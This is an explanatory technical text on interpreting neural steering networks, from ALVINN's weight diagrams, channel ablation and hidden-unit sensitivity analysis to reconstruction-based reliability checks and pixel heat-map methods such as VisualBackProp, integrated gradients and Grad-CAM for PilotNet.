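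The left-edge detector has positive weights to a wide range of steering directions because the left edge alone can't determine which way to steer. If the left edge is at column 10 of the image, the road's centre is at column 14 when the road is 8 pixels wide and at column 18 when it is 16 pixels wide. The network therefore needs another unit to detect the right edge. On roads of constant width, the position of one edge fixes the position of the other, so a single hidden unit can match the whole road.

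The diagrams therefore describe a network trained on a certain kind of road, not a general method of steering. Networks that Pomerleau trained on multi-lane roads had hidden units that responded to the painted lines. The diagrams also depend on the output encoding. With one node per direction, some hidden units had very different weights to neighbouring nodes.

### What the diagrams left unexplained

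The left-edge detector also had large weights from the column of pixels at the far right of the image. Pomerleau called them puzzling and said they didn't quite fit his interpretation. If those pixels hardly changed during training, the weights would act like part of the unit's constant and have little effect on the steering. But they could also pick up something at the side of the road that happened to correlate with the correct steering direction. We can't tell which from the diagram, because it shows the weights but not how much each pixel varies.

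Pomerleau chose these units because they were easy to read. He said a less obvious unit, from a network trained on a single-lane road, was more typical. Its weights had a clear structure and it evidently detected something, but he could not tell from the diagram exactly how it helped the van follow the road. He also could not see how the four units worked together, because each diagram shows only one. He concluded that reading diagrams by eye gives only a rough explanation, and then measured each unit's contribution over many road positions.

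### The range-finder channel

Input channels can carry distance as well as colour. The 1988 version of ALVINN received a camera image and an image of 8 by 32 pixels from a laser range finder, with higher values for closer objects. Each of its 29 hidden units had weights from both the camera and the range finder, so Pomerleau could compare the two in one diagram. In the two-road filter, obstacles at the sides raised the activation, and obstacles in the middle, where the unit's roads would be, lowered it. The range-finder weights were much smaller than the camera weights but supported the same interpretation.

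Small weights suggest that a channel has little influence, but they don't prove it, because their effects can add up. If all 256 range-finder weights were 0.02 and every range value rose by 1, the hidden unit's total would rise by 5.12. The same rise in one camera pixel with a weight of 1 would add only 1. Pomerleau therefore tested the channel directly by giving the network normal video but replacing the range-finder image with a constant one that contained no obstacles. The van's driving did not get noticeably worse.

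Pomerleau's test is better evidence than the weights because it measures the effect on the van, but it applies only to the conditions in which he ran it. A constant image without obstacles is close to what the range finder would record on a clear road, so the test shows that the network could follow such a road without range information, but not what it would do if an obstacle appeared. Pomerleau expected the range finder to matter much more off the road, where avoiding obstacles is a larger part of the task.

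He later decided that several sensors were redundant within one network, so he gave each network a single image, either video for following a road or laser range data for avoiding obstacles. When he combined two such networks, the road-following network steered unless the obstacle network output a sharp turn, in which case the latter took over. This arrangement is easier to explain than the 1988 network because any swerve produced by the obstacle network must be a response to the range data, its only input.

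### Colour filters in convolutional networks

The shared colour weights in Pomerleau's experiment amount to a convolutional filter one pixel wide. PilotNet's first-layer filters are larger and have 75 weights each, 25 for each of the three planes that Bojarski and colleagues call Y (brightness), U and V (colour). In a common definition,

*U* = −0.147*R* − 0.289*G* + 0.436*B*

The coefficients of *U* have the same signs as the weights that Pomerleau's network learned, positive for blue and negative for red and green. In effect, PilotNet receives as input a contrast that Pomerleau's network had to learn. For the three pixels in the table, *U* is 4.4 for the sunlit road, 6.0 for the shadowed road and −24.6 for the grass.

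One can read a first-layer filter much like the grid of a weight diagram. If all its U weights are positive, it responds to bluish patches. If they are positive on the left and negative on the right, it responds to an edge between a bluish area and one that isn't, such as a paved road beside grass. The same pattern in the Y weights detects a change in brightness.

What a filter detects depends on what its input channels contain. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compared several inputs for a steering network, including an ordinary red, green and blue image and a set of edges that a program had already found in each colour channel. Another input used greyscale versions of the current frame and the frames 10 and 20 steps earlier as its channels. In a network with that input, a filter with positive weights for the current frame and negative weights for an earlier one would detect change over time rather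 than colour.

A first-layer filter does not connect directly to the steering directions, because more layers lie between it and the output, so it lacks the half of the weight diagram that shows those weights.

### Why multiplying the weights stops working

A pixel in ALVINN can affect an output node by only four routes, one through each hidden unit. If pixel *i* brightens slightly, the total going into node *j* changes by that amount times

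Σ *v*ⱼₖ (1 − *h*ₖ²) *w*ₖᵢ

where *w*ₖᵢ is the weight from the pixel to hidden unit *k*, *v*ⱼₖ is the weight from that unit to the node, and *h*ₖ is the unit's activation. The factor in brackets is the slope of the hyperbolic tangent. It is 1 when the activation is 0 and falls to about 0.1 when the activation is 0.95, but it is never negative. A route with two positive weights therefore raises the node on every image, though by different amounts. This is why Pomerleau could read the direction of each hidden unit's effect from the signs of its weights.

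PilotNet has far more routes. Its five convolutional layers have 24, 36, 48, 64 and 64 feature maps, and three more layers of 100, 50 and 10 units come before the output. Even if each feature map is counted as a single node, more than 8 trillion routes lead from one colour plane to the steering command.

If every layer computed only weighted sums, multiplying the layers' weights together would give a single weight from each pixel to the output, however many routes connected them. Those weights would form a picture as readable as one of ALVINN's. The nonlinear functions between the layers prevent this. Many networks use a function that keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit with a negative total blocks every route through it. Which units block routes depends on the image.

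Suppose two routes connect a pixel to the output, and the product of the weights is 6 along the first and −4 along the second. When both routes are open, raising the pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. If a shadow elsewhere in the image blocks the first route, the same change lowers the output by 0.4. The pixel's effect on the steering has reversed, although no weights have changed. One can still calculate that effect for a particular image, but no single value holds for all images.

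Colour becomes harder to interpret for the same reason. Three weights describe how Pomerleau's first layer combined red, green and blue, but a unit several layers deep may respond to orange and blue and not to the hues in between. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) measured how units' responses changed with hue. The responses were highly nonlinear in the wide, shallow networks and closer to linear in the narrow, deep ones. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine how complicated a network's use of colour will be, so it is safer to measure the responses than to guess them from the design.

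### Removing one channel

Pomerleau's test of the range finder works on a network of any size. Replacing a channel with a constant and measuring what happens to the output is now known as channel ablation. *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering* (2021) applied it to the colours in NVIDIA's steering network, using recorded driving images. Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, a later version of the study, give the formula for changing a pixel's value *v* in one channel as

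*v*′ = (1 − α)*v* + α*c*

where *c* is 0 to darken the channel or 255 to lighten it. When α is 1, every pixel has the same value and the channel no longer carries any information.

The table gives the network's mean accuracy, a percentage score for how closely its steering matched the driver's. When α was only 0.02, the score was about 88% for every colour.

| Change to one channel | Red | Green | Blue |
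|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the way to 0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| 20% of the way to 255 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| All the way to 0 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| All the way to 255 | 45.1 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| All the way to 0, after retraining | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| All the way to 255, after retraining | 87.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 |

In the table, the colour that matters most to the network depends on how the channel is changed. Small changes did the most damage when made to red. Setting a channel to 0 did the most damage for blue, which was slightly worse than green, and setting a channel to 255 did the most damage for green. An ablation result should therefore state the constant that replaced the channel, since one constant may produce far stranger images than another.

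Networks retrained on images with altered channels steered almost as well with any one of the three colours missing, so the remaining two evidently contain enough information for the task. Much of the original network's drop in accuracy must therefore have come from its unfamiliarity with such images, and only a little from missing information. The original network depended on the channel having normal values, which does not mean it needed the colour to find the road.

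The effect of changing a colour channel also depends on where in the system one changes it. In a network with YUV input, like PilotNet, setting the camera's blue channel to a constant alters all three planes, because blue contributes to brightness as well as colour. Setting the U plane to a constant would leave the brightness plane intact. Shen and colleagues found that steering was more sensitive to changes in colour and brightness channels than to blur, noise or lens distortion, and most sensitive to changes in overall intensity. To test reliance on colour specifically, it is therefore best to keep brightness the same.

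In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) changed the colours of the camera images while a version of NVIDIA's network drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They trained a separate network for each simulator and tested it on ten roads, with five strengths of each change. Both networks completed every road with normal images. With greyscale images, the success rate was 66% in Udacity and 88% in Donkey Car. When the colour channels were swapped, inverted or averaged with one another, the rates were 24% and 82%.

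Most of the greyscale runs succeeded, so the networks could often drive without colour. The false colours did more harm than greyscale in both simulators, especially in Udacity, where a network that had learned to use a colour contrast may have received that contrast reversed. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference between the simulators is probably due to how each one models the car's movement, but the two networks may also have learned to use colour differently.

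Lambertenghi and colleagues' network had two outputs, steering and throttle, and the failures help to show which one a colour change affected. In Udacity, the car left the road in all 38 failures with false colours. In Donkey Car, stronger colour saturation caused 27 failures, and in every one the car ran out of time without leaving the road. The researchers attribute these failures to the speed control. Saturation mainly affected the throttle in Donkey Car, but someone who only counted failures could conclude that it mattered a great deal to the steering.

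## Measuring what each hidden unit contributes to the steering decision

Removing a colour channel shows whether the steering depends on it, but not what the hidden units do with it. Weight diagrams help only when the pattern is easy to recognize. Pomerleau demonstrated a procedure he called hidden unit sensitivity analysis on a hard-to-interpret hidden unit that he had described as more typical than the others. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) later devoted a paper to the method, *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

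Neuroscientists had long studied vision by showing an animal many patterns and recording which ones made a particular neuron respond. Because Pomerleau knew every outgoing weight in ALVINN, he could measure not only when a hidden unit responded but also how its response affected the steering.

### From response to contribution

The van can be too far to one side of the road, and it can point in the wrong direction. In the camera image, these errors appear as changes in the road's position and orientation, so those are the two things Pomerleau varied. The procedure has four steps:

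1. Give the network images in which the road's position and orientation change in small steps, and record the hidden unit's activation for each.
2. For each image, find the output node for the correct steering direction and look up the weight from the hidden unit to that node.
3. Multiply the activation by the weight to get the unit's contribution to the correct node.
4. Do the same for the other hidden units and add up the contributions.

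If *j* is the correct node for an image, *h*ₖ the activation of hidden unit *k* and *v*ⱼₖ the weight between them, the total going into the node is

*b*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ₁*h*₁ + *v*ⱼ₂*h*₂ + *v*ⱼ₃*h*₃ + *v*ⱼ₄*h*₄

where *b*ⱼ is the node's constant. This is the sum that ALVINN itself computes, so the contributions are exact and not estimates.

Pomerleau plotted the results as surfaces over all combinations of position and orientation. The activation of his typical unit was positive when the road was on the left or pointed left, and negative when the road was on the right or pointed right. The unit had positive weights to the left-turn nodes, as the weight diagram had suggested, but negative weights to the nodes for driving nearly straight ahead.

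The product of the two surfaces was high for left turns, as expected. It also had a ridge along the middle, where the correct response was to drive straight. On those images, the unit's activation and the weight were both negative, so the contribution was positive. The same effect produced a smaller peak for extreme right turns. A unit that looked like a left-turn detector therefore contributed positively to the correct node for a large share of road positions, and negatively for only a few.

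The ridge ran diagonally across the plot because different views can require the same steering. A road in the centre of the image that points left requires the same steering as a road on the left that points straight ahead.

### A worked example with four units

Suppose the road runs straight up the middle of the image, so the correct node is the one for straight ahead. The table gives invented numbers for four hidden units, with the constants set to zero. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a wrong node, the one for a sharp right turn.

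| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight to straight | Contribution to straight | Weight to sharp right | Contribution to sharp right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.80 | −1.4 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.27 | −1.6 | −1.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.28 | 1.8 | −1.26 |
| Total | | | 1.15 | | −0.86 |

The hyperbolic tangent turns the totals into activations of 0.82 for straight ahead and −0.70 for sharp right, and the van drives straight. Unit 1 supports this decision because its negative activation and negative weight multiply to give a positive contribution. In ALVINN, an activation of −0.8 is as strong a signal as 0.8, and a unit's signal is weak only when its activation is near zero.

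Units 2 and 4 both lower the total for the correct node, straight, but they lower the total for sharp right by more. Unit 2 adds 1.17 to the lead of straight over sharp right and unit 4 adds 0.98, while units 1 and 3 together reduce the lead by 0.14. Removing units 2 and 4 would raise the total for straight from 1.15 to 1.70 and the total for sharp right from −0.86 to 1.84. Under the strongest-node rule, the van would then turn sharply right and leave the road.

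### Units that suppress wrong directions

Pomerleau found this division of labour in a network trained on a single-lane road. Hidden units 1 and 3 activated the correct output node. Each covered positions and orientations that the other missed, so their total contribution was always positive, though somewhat lower for sharp left turns. Units 2 and 4 reduced the correct node's activation in almost every case.

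He reasoned that these two units must be useful in some other way, because training included weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights that do not help to reduce the error. Purely harmful units would have lost their connections to the output.

Pomerleau then repeated the analysis for a wrong node, 15 places along the row of 30 from the correct one. Units 2 and 4 were crucial for keeping this node off, especially on images that called for a shallow turn, which the other two units did not handle. With all four units working, the wrong node's activation stayed close to −1 for every road position and orientation.

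Unit 2's function was hard to tell from its activation alone, which was positive for a wide range of roads. Someone who recorded only its responses might have called it a general road detector. Its function became clear only after Pomerleau multiplied the activation by the weight to a node that should be off. However, he plotted only one such node, and a network can suppress a steering direction far from the correct one while leaving a nearer one too active.

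A unit can also make a large contribution without responding to anything in the image. If its activation were 0.9 on every image and its weight to a node were 1, it would always add 0.9 to that node, which has the same effect as raising the node's constant term by 0.9. In Pomerleau's plots, such a unit's activation would be a flat surface.

### Finding gaps in the training

Pomerleau also analysed two networks that he had deliberately trained badly. He trained one only on straight stretches and right turns, without the shifted copies of each image that he normally added. Nothing in its weight diagram looked wrong, but when he plotted the activation of the correct output node for all road positions, the activation was strongly negative wherever the road required a left turn. He trained the other only on straight road, and its plot showed that it could not respond correctly to sharp turns in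 either direction.

This was useful because it showed which situations needed more training examples before the van reached them. But the plots that exposed the gaps showed the activation of an output node, so running the same images through the network and checking the steering would have exposed them too. The hidden-unit plots also show how the failure happens, such as which units lower the activation of the left-turn nodes and whether any raise it.

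### Rebuilding the image from the hidden units

Sensitivity analysis covers only the kinds of image that the researcher chooses in advance, and the van may encounter other kinds on the road. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau therefore used the hidden units to check whether the current image resembled the training images. He added a second set of 30 by 32 output nodes and trained the network both to steer and to reproduce the input image on those nodes. A network that reproduces its input is called an autoencoder.

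The few hidden units can store how the training images differ from one another, such as in the position of the road edges, but not 960 arbitrary pixel values. The network can therefore rebuild an image of a familiar road fairly well, but it cannot represent a road with an extra lane.

Pomerleau compared the input image *I* with the reconstruction *R* by calculating their correlation

ρ(*I*, *R*) = (mean of *IR* − mean of *I* × mean of *R*) / (σ_I × σ_R)

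where *IR* is the set of products of corresponding pixels, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two images. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. It is 0 when the images match apart from brightness and contrast, 1 when they are uncorrelated, and 2 when one is the negative of the other. He chose correlation because the overall brightness and contrast of the reconstruction could vary even on a familiar road.

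A row of four pixels with a painted line at each end might have the values 1, −1, −1 and 1. If the network reconstructs them as 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the correlation is 1 and the error is 0, although every pixel is off by 0.5. If the right-hand line is missing, the last input pixel is −1. If the network still produces the same reconstruction, with a line at each end, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the error rises to 0.42.

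Pomerleau got the same result on the artificial two-lane road with a missing stretch of lane marking, where the steering hill had not indicated a problem. The reconstruction filled in the missing stretch, and subtracting one image from the other showed where the gap was.

The correlation between the reconstruction error and the steering error was 0.92 on a quarter-mile stretch that changed from a single-lane road to a two-lane street. Both errors rose when the second lane appeared, which may explain some of the correlation. The result is therefore good evidence that the method detects an unfamiliar road, but weaker evidence that it can rank small errors on a familiar one.

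The extra output array gave much better results than running ALVINN's existing weights backwards. In the backwards method, Pomerleau fed the hidden activations back through the input weights to produce an image, and the correlation with steering error on the same stretch was 0.76. This method did worse partly because a network trained only to steer may not distinguish between two views that need the same response, in which case the rebuilt image shows both roads at once.

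Pomerleau used the reconstruction error much as he had used the shape of the hill, to recognize intersections and to choose among networks trained for different roads. He also used it to slow the van down when the network was unreliable. Choosing among networks this way let the system drive the van on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

Pomerleau identified a drawback of training the network to reconstruct its input image, which is that the hidden units have to encode everything in the image, including details that have nothing to do with steering. In a small demonstration with two images that both called for driving straight ahead, two of the four hidden units learned to tell the images apart. Their weights to the steering nodes were almost zero, so they would contribute almost nothing to the steering. The reconstruction was meant as a check on the network, but it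 had changed what the network learned. Pomerleau saw no loss of steering quality in his tests. He suggested giving the reconstruction its own hidden units if steering did get worse, but did not know whether the reconstruction error would then still predict steering mistakes.

### When familiarity misleads

A network may have no difficulty steering from an unusual image. When Pomerleau ran the weights backwards, the error rose on a left turn sharper than most in the training set, even though the network steered it correctly. A new kind of tree beside the road could also raise the error, even if the network steered correctly.

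Later researchers had this problem with larger networks. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes SelfOracle, a program that reconstructs a driving network's camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstructions are poor. It could detect signs of trouble about six seconds before the car misbehaved. But the false-alarm rate was 10% when the researchers set the threshold for 5%, and 5% when they set it for 1%. They attributed the extra false alarms to test tracks that differed from the training conditions but weren't hard enough to make the car fail.

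An autoencoder can also fail to flag an unfamiliar input. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give an example with two input numbers that are always equal in the training data. The autoencoder can store the pair as one number and copy it to both outputs. After training on pairs between (1, 1) and (2, 2), it could also perfectly reproduce (1000, 1000), which is far from any training pair. ALVINN's pixels cannot go above 1, which rules out such an extreme case, but a low reconstruction error still shows only that the hidden units can describe the image. They may also be able to describe images that the network never learned to steer by.

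A network's internal activations can help explain a steering error, but they are not always the best way to predict it. For ALVINN with the added output array, the shape of the steering hill alone had a correlation of 0.90 with the steering error, almost as high as the 0.92 for reconstruction. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) compared two ways of predicting when a planner called VAD would choose a trajectory far from the human driver's. A monitor that read the planner's internal activations scored 0.868, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the predicted trajectory scored 0.924.

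### Larger networks in a simulator

Sensitivity analysis needs a few meaningful quantities that the researcher can vary smoothly. Driving has two obvious ones, position and heading, but Pomerleau expected such quantities to be harder to find in other tasks. In recognizing handwritten letters, for example, a letter's position on the page usually does not matter. He suggested grouping letters that produce similar hidden activations, guessing what they have in common, and varying that property to test the guess.

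Each extra quantity with 11 settings multiplies the number of images by 11, so position and heading take 121 images, while six quantities take almost 1.8 million. On a real road, it is also hard to change the heading while keeping everything else fixed, so a simulator is the natural place to run the procedure for a larger network.

The simulator that Bojarski and colleagues built for PilotNet altered recorded video frames to show the view from wherever the network's steering would have taken the car, and logged the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. One could instead set these two values directly and record the activations of the ten units in PilotNet's last hidden layer. Multiplying each unit's activation by its outgoing weight and adding the results to the constant would give the total input to the steering output, as in ALVINN. But because PilotNet has only one output,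 a unit cannot suppress wrong steering directions separately.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, did something very similar with eight units. Their network processed the camera image with convolutional layers and passed the result to a small controller, which controlled a car's steering and speed in VISTA, a simulator based on recorded driving. The researchers let the network drive from random starting points and plotted a unit's average activation against the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. One unit distinguished more finely between situations in which the car was right of centre.

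Because the car drove itself, the plots covered the positions it reached. This makes them more relevant to normal driving than plots made from an evenly spaced grid of positions, but they include little data from rare positions, where a failure may be most likely.

The eight units also passed information to one another from one moment to the next. A unit could therefore affect the steering indirectly, so its weight to the steering output would not capture its whole effect. Wang and colleagues instead removed one unit at a time and measured the fraction of the path that the car completed without crashing. With the full network, the car completed the whole path.

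| Removed unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The researchers had described each unit with a short set of yes-or-no rules that predicted its activation from the car's speed, position, heading and the curvature of the road. Units 3 and 4 depended mostly on speed, and the rules found no pattern in unit 7. The researchers therefore suspected that some units could be removed without much loss. Removing any one of these three made little difference, which is good evidence for the descriptions. The network may still need information about speed, because units 3 and 4 both carried it and one may have compensated for the loss of the other.

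A reader can easily inspect eight plots, but not hundreds. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a larger network that controlled a simulated running robot, they had 128 units to interpret and found the rules much harder to follow. Ten combinations of the activations accounted for 82% of their variation, which let the researchers shorten the rules considerably. However, each combination mixes many units, so it may be harder to name than a single unit.

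For current driving models, researchers can first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a set of more readable features, and then calculate what each feature contributes. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this for a model that scores candidate trajectories. They estimated a feature's contribution to a score as

(slope of the score with respect to the feature) × (activation − average activation)

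The slope replaces ALVINN's outgoing weight because several nonlinear steps may separate the feature from the score. Subtracting the average removes the part of the activation that never changes. A feature with a negative slope still raises the score when it is less active than usual. The slope describes only very small changes, so the researchers checked the most important features by setting each one to its average and measuring how far the score moved.

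In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active while the model selected a straight trajectory. The feature's contribution to that trajectory was negative. As with ALVINN's unit 2, the activation alone would have given the wrong impression of the feature's effect.

Even measuring every hidden unit's contribution doesn't show which part of the image a unit responds to. Shifting a photograph of ALVINN's dirt road sideways moves the ditch and the road edge together, so a unit that follows the ditch produces the same plot as one that follows the edge.

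## Heat maps of the pixels that influence steering

A heat map shows the estimated influence of each pixel in a particular image on the network's steering. Several methods can calculate this estimate, and they can give different results for the same image and network. NVIDIA's group wanted a method that could run in a moving car, and published one in *VisualBackProp* (2016).

### From the deepest layer back to the image

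The method relies on a difference between the layers of a convolutional network. The feature maps of the first layers are detailed but respond to many things that have nothing to do with steering. Those of the last layers contain mostly relevant information but are very coarse. VisualBackProp combines them in six steps:

1. Run the image through the network as usual and keep each layer's feature maps, with negative values already replaced by zero.
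2. Average the feature maps within each layer, position by position, to get one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it.
4. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
5. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map, and repeat until the result is the size of the image.
6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a small network has two convolutional layers, and the deeper layer has two feature maps, A and B, with four positions each. The input image shows a tree's shadow down the left side and a painted line running from the bottom centre to the top right.

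| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Map B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The shallower layer has 4 by 4 positions, so the enlargement copies each deep value into a 2 by 2 block. The next table shows the calculation row by row.

| Row | Shallow average | Deep average, enlarged | Product | Product ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
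| 1 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0.67, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0.67, 0, 1, 0 |

The shallow layer responds twice as strongly to the shadow as to the line, but the deep layer responds mainly on the right, so the line ends up brighter in the heat map. The deep layer alone would show only that the line is somewhere on the right. Enlarging the result once more makes it cover the whole image.

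PilotNet's filters overlap, so the enlargement spreads each value over a 5-by-5 or 3-by-3 patch and adds the values where patches overlap. The network's deepest feature maps are only one position high and 18 wide. *Visualizations for regressing wheel steering angles in self driving cars with Keras* (2016), a blog post about experiments with a copy of the network, notes that the deepest layer alone gives a map of the image's columns. All the vertical detail in a PilotNet heat map therefore comes from the earlier layers.

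VisualBackProp is fast because it reuses activations that the network has already computed in order to steer. PilotNet computes its last convolutional layer by applying 64 filters to 64 feature maps, which makes 4,096 combinations at each position. For that layer, VisualBackProp enlarges a single averaged map, with every weight set to 1. The method took an average of 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics chip. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, which leaves ample time to draw the map while driving. NVIDIA's test car displayed the map on a monitor.

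### No left or right

The speed comes at a price, which is easiest to see from a formula in *VisualBackProp*. The paper proves that the value the method assigns to a pixel *X* is

*c* × γ(*X*) × Σ (product of the activations along a path)

where *c* is a constant, γ(*X*) is the pixel's value, and the sum runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. The formula contains no weights and no steering command. The paper also defines a fuller measure of a pixel's contribution, which multiplies each activation *a* on the path by *w*/(*a* + *b*), where *w* is the connection's weight and *b* a constant belonging to the unit. It argues that leaving out this factor makes little difference when the filters are small. But weights can be negative, and a path that lowers a deep activation in the fuller measure raises the brightness of the heat map.

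Even the fuller measure ends at the last convolutional layer, before PilotNet's three fully connected layers convert the detected features into a left or right turn. Reversing the sign of the final weights and constant would make the car steer left wherever it used to steer right, but its heat maps would stay the same. They would also stay the same if all the final weights were zero and the car ignored the image. The same objection appears in the earlier blog post, about its own, very similar method of multiplying layer averages.

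A bright region strongly activates features throughout the convolutional layers, so it may influence the steering. A completely dark region is more informative, because if every deep feature map is zero there, the fully connected layers receive only zeros from that part of the image. But the absence of a feature can still affect the steering, as when a lane line disappears.

### What PilotNet's maps highlighted

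In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied the method to PilotNet. On a marked road, the map highlighted the dashed and solid lane lines and the lower parts of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the parked cars, which marked the edge of the drivable area, and on another road it highlighted the grass along the edge. It also highlighted roadside bushes and a partly hidden construction vehicle. As far as the group knew, the training data had never included such a vehicle, at least not in that pose.

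Bojarski and colleagues concluded that PilotNet had learned cues that make sense to a human driver, including some that engineers were unlikely to have thought to program. But like the group's earlier feature maps of an unpaved road, the highlighting shows only that these objects activated PilotNet's features, not how they affected the steering. The group therefore tested the maps by shifting the highlighted pixels, which changed the steering far more than shifting the background did.

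*VisualBackProp* contains less flattering examples from two networks trained to predict the steering-wheel angle on public driving data from the company Udacity. The group trained them on 190,000 greyscale images and kept 20,000 for testing. As training progressed, the maps of a sample image gradually concentrated on the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left-hand marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right-hand one. In another image, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. On a sharp turn where one network was wrong by more than 20 degrees, the map highlighted a poor cue.

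That last case suggests that a map of this kind can be used to detect when the network has no good feature to steer by, even though it can't show why the car turned one way and not the other. One image isn't enough to show how often poor maps and large errors occur together. The rescaling in step 6 also makes the maps harder to interpret, because it gives every map a maximum of 1, whether the features behind it were strong or barely active.

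### Slopes and contributions

Other methods start from the output, so they can distinguish pixels that push the steering to the right from pixels that push it to the left. Below, *y* is the curvature that the network outputs, with right turns positive, as in PilotNet.

The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel:

*s*ᵢ = ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ

Back-propagation can calculate all the slopes in one backward pass. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a large value marks a pixel where a small change would most change the prediction, though maps of individual pixels tend to be noisy. The sign of *s*ᵢ gives the direction, so if it is positive, brightening the pixel slightly would steer the car further right.

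A pixel's slope doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to the steering. If a network computed only a weighted sum of its pixels, the slopes would be the weights, and the map would be the same for every image. The slope can also be zero for a pixel that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example that is easy to adapt to steering. Suppose the curvature rises by 0.02 as a patch's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. If the patch has a brightness of 2, the slope there is zero, although the car would be driving straight without the patch.

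Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′, often a completely black one. It gradually changes the baseline into the image and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*y*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 0.02 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.01. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives a contribution of 0.02, which is the whole turn. The contributions of all the pixels always add up to *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*′), a property known as completeness, so each contribution is an amount of curvature.

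A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. Each step needs its own gradient, so the method is far slower than VisualBackProp. The result also depends on the images between the baseline and the input, which are darkened copies of the scene when the baseline is black. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different route from baseline to image, and any such route preserves completeness.

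Complete methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two cues, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to the first cue. Another complete method switches on the cues one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each cue half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

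### Grad-CAM for a steering angle

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, calculates slopes for the feature maps of a deep layer instead of the pixels. For a feature map *A*ᵏ with *Z* positions, it computes one weight,

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

and then adds up the weighted maps:

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The method was designed for classifiers, where *y* is the score for a class such as "cat", and the ReLU removes regions that lower that score. When *y* is curvature, the ReLU removes all regions that push the car left.

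In the earlier grid, suppose α is 0.01 for map A and −0.01 for map B. The weighted sum is 0 at the top left, 0.02 at the top right, and −0.02 at both bottom positions. Grad-CAM highlights only the top right, where the sum is positive. Reversing the sign of the slopes makes Grad-CAM highlight the two bottom positions instead, which push the car left. VisualBackProp gave the upper and lower parts of the line the same brightness because it averaged A and B without regard to their effects on steering.

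Grad-CAM is also coarse on this grid. The image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 by 14 positions in their last convolutional layer, but in PilotNet's last convolutional layer the method can only mark vertical stripes.

Grad-CAM can also omit the feature map that matters most for steering, because it averages each map's slopes over all positions. This does little harm when the network is classifying images, since a cat raises the score for "cat" wherever it appears. But a lane line usually makes the network steer away from it, so if a feature map detects lines anywhere in the image, its slopes may be positive on one side and negative on the other. Their average is then close to zero, and Grad-CAM leaves the map out.

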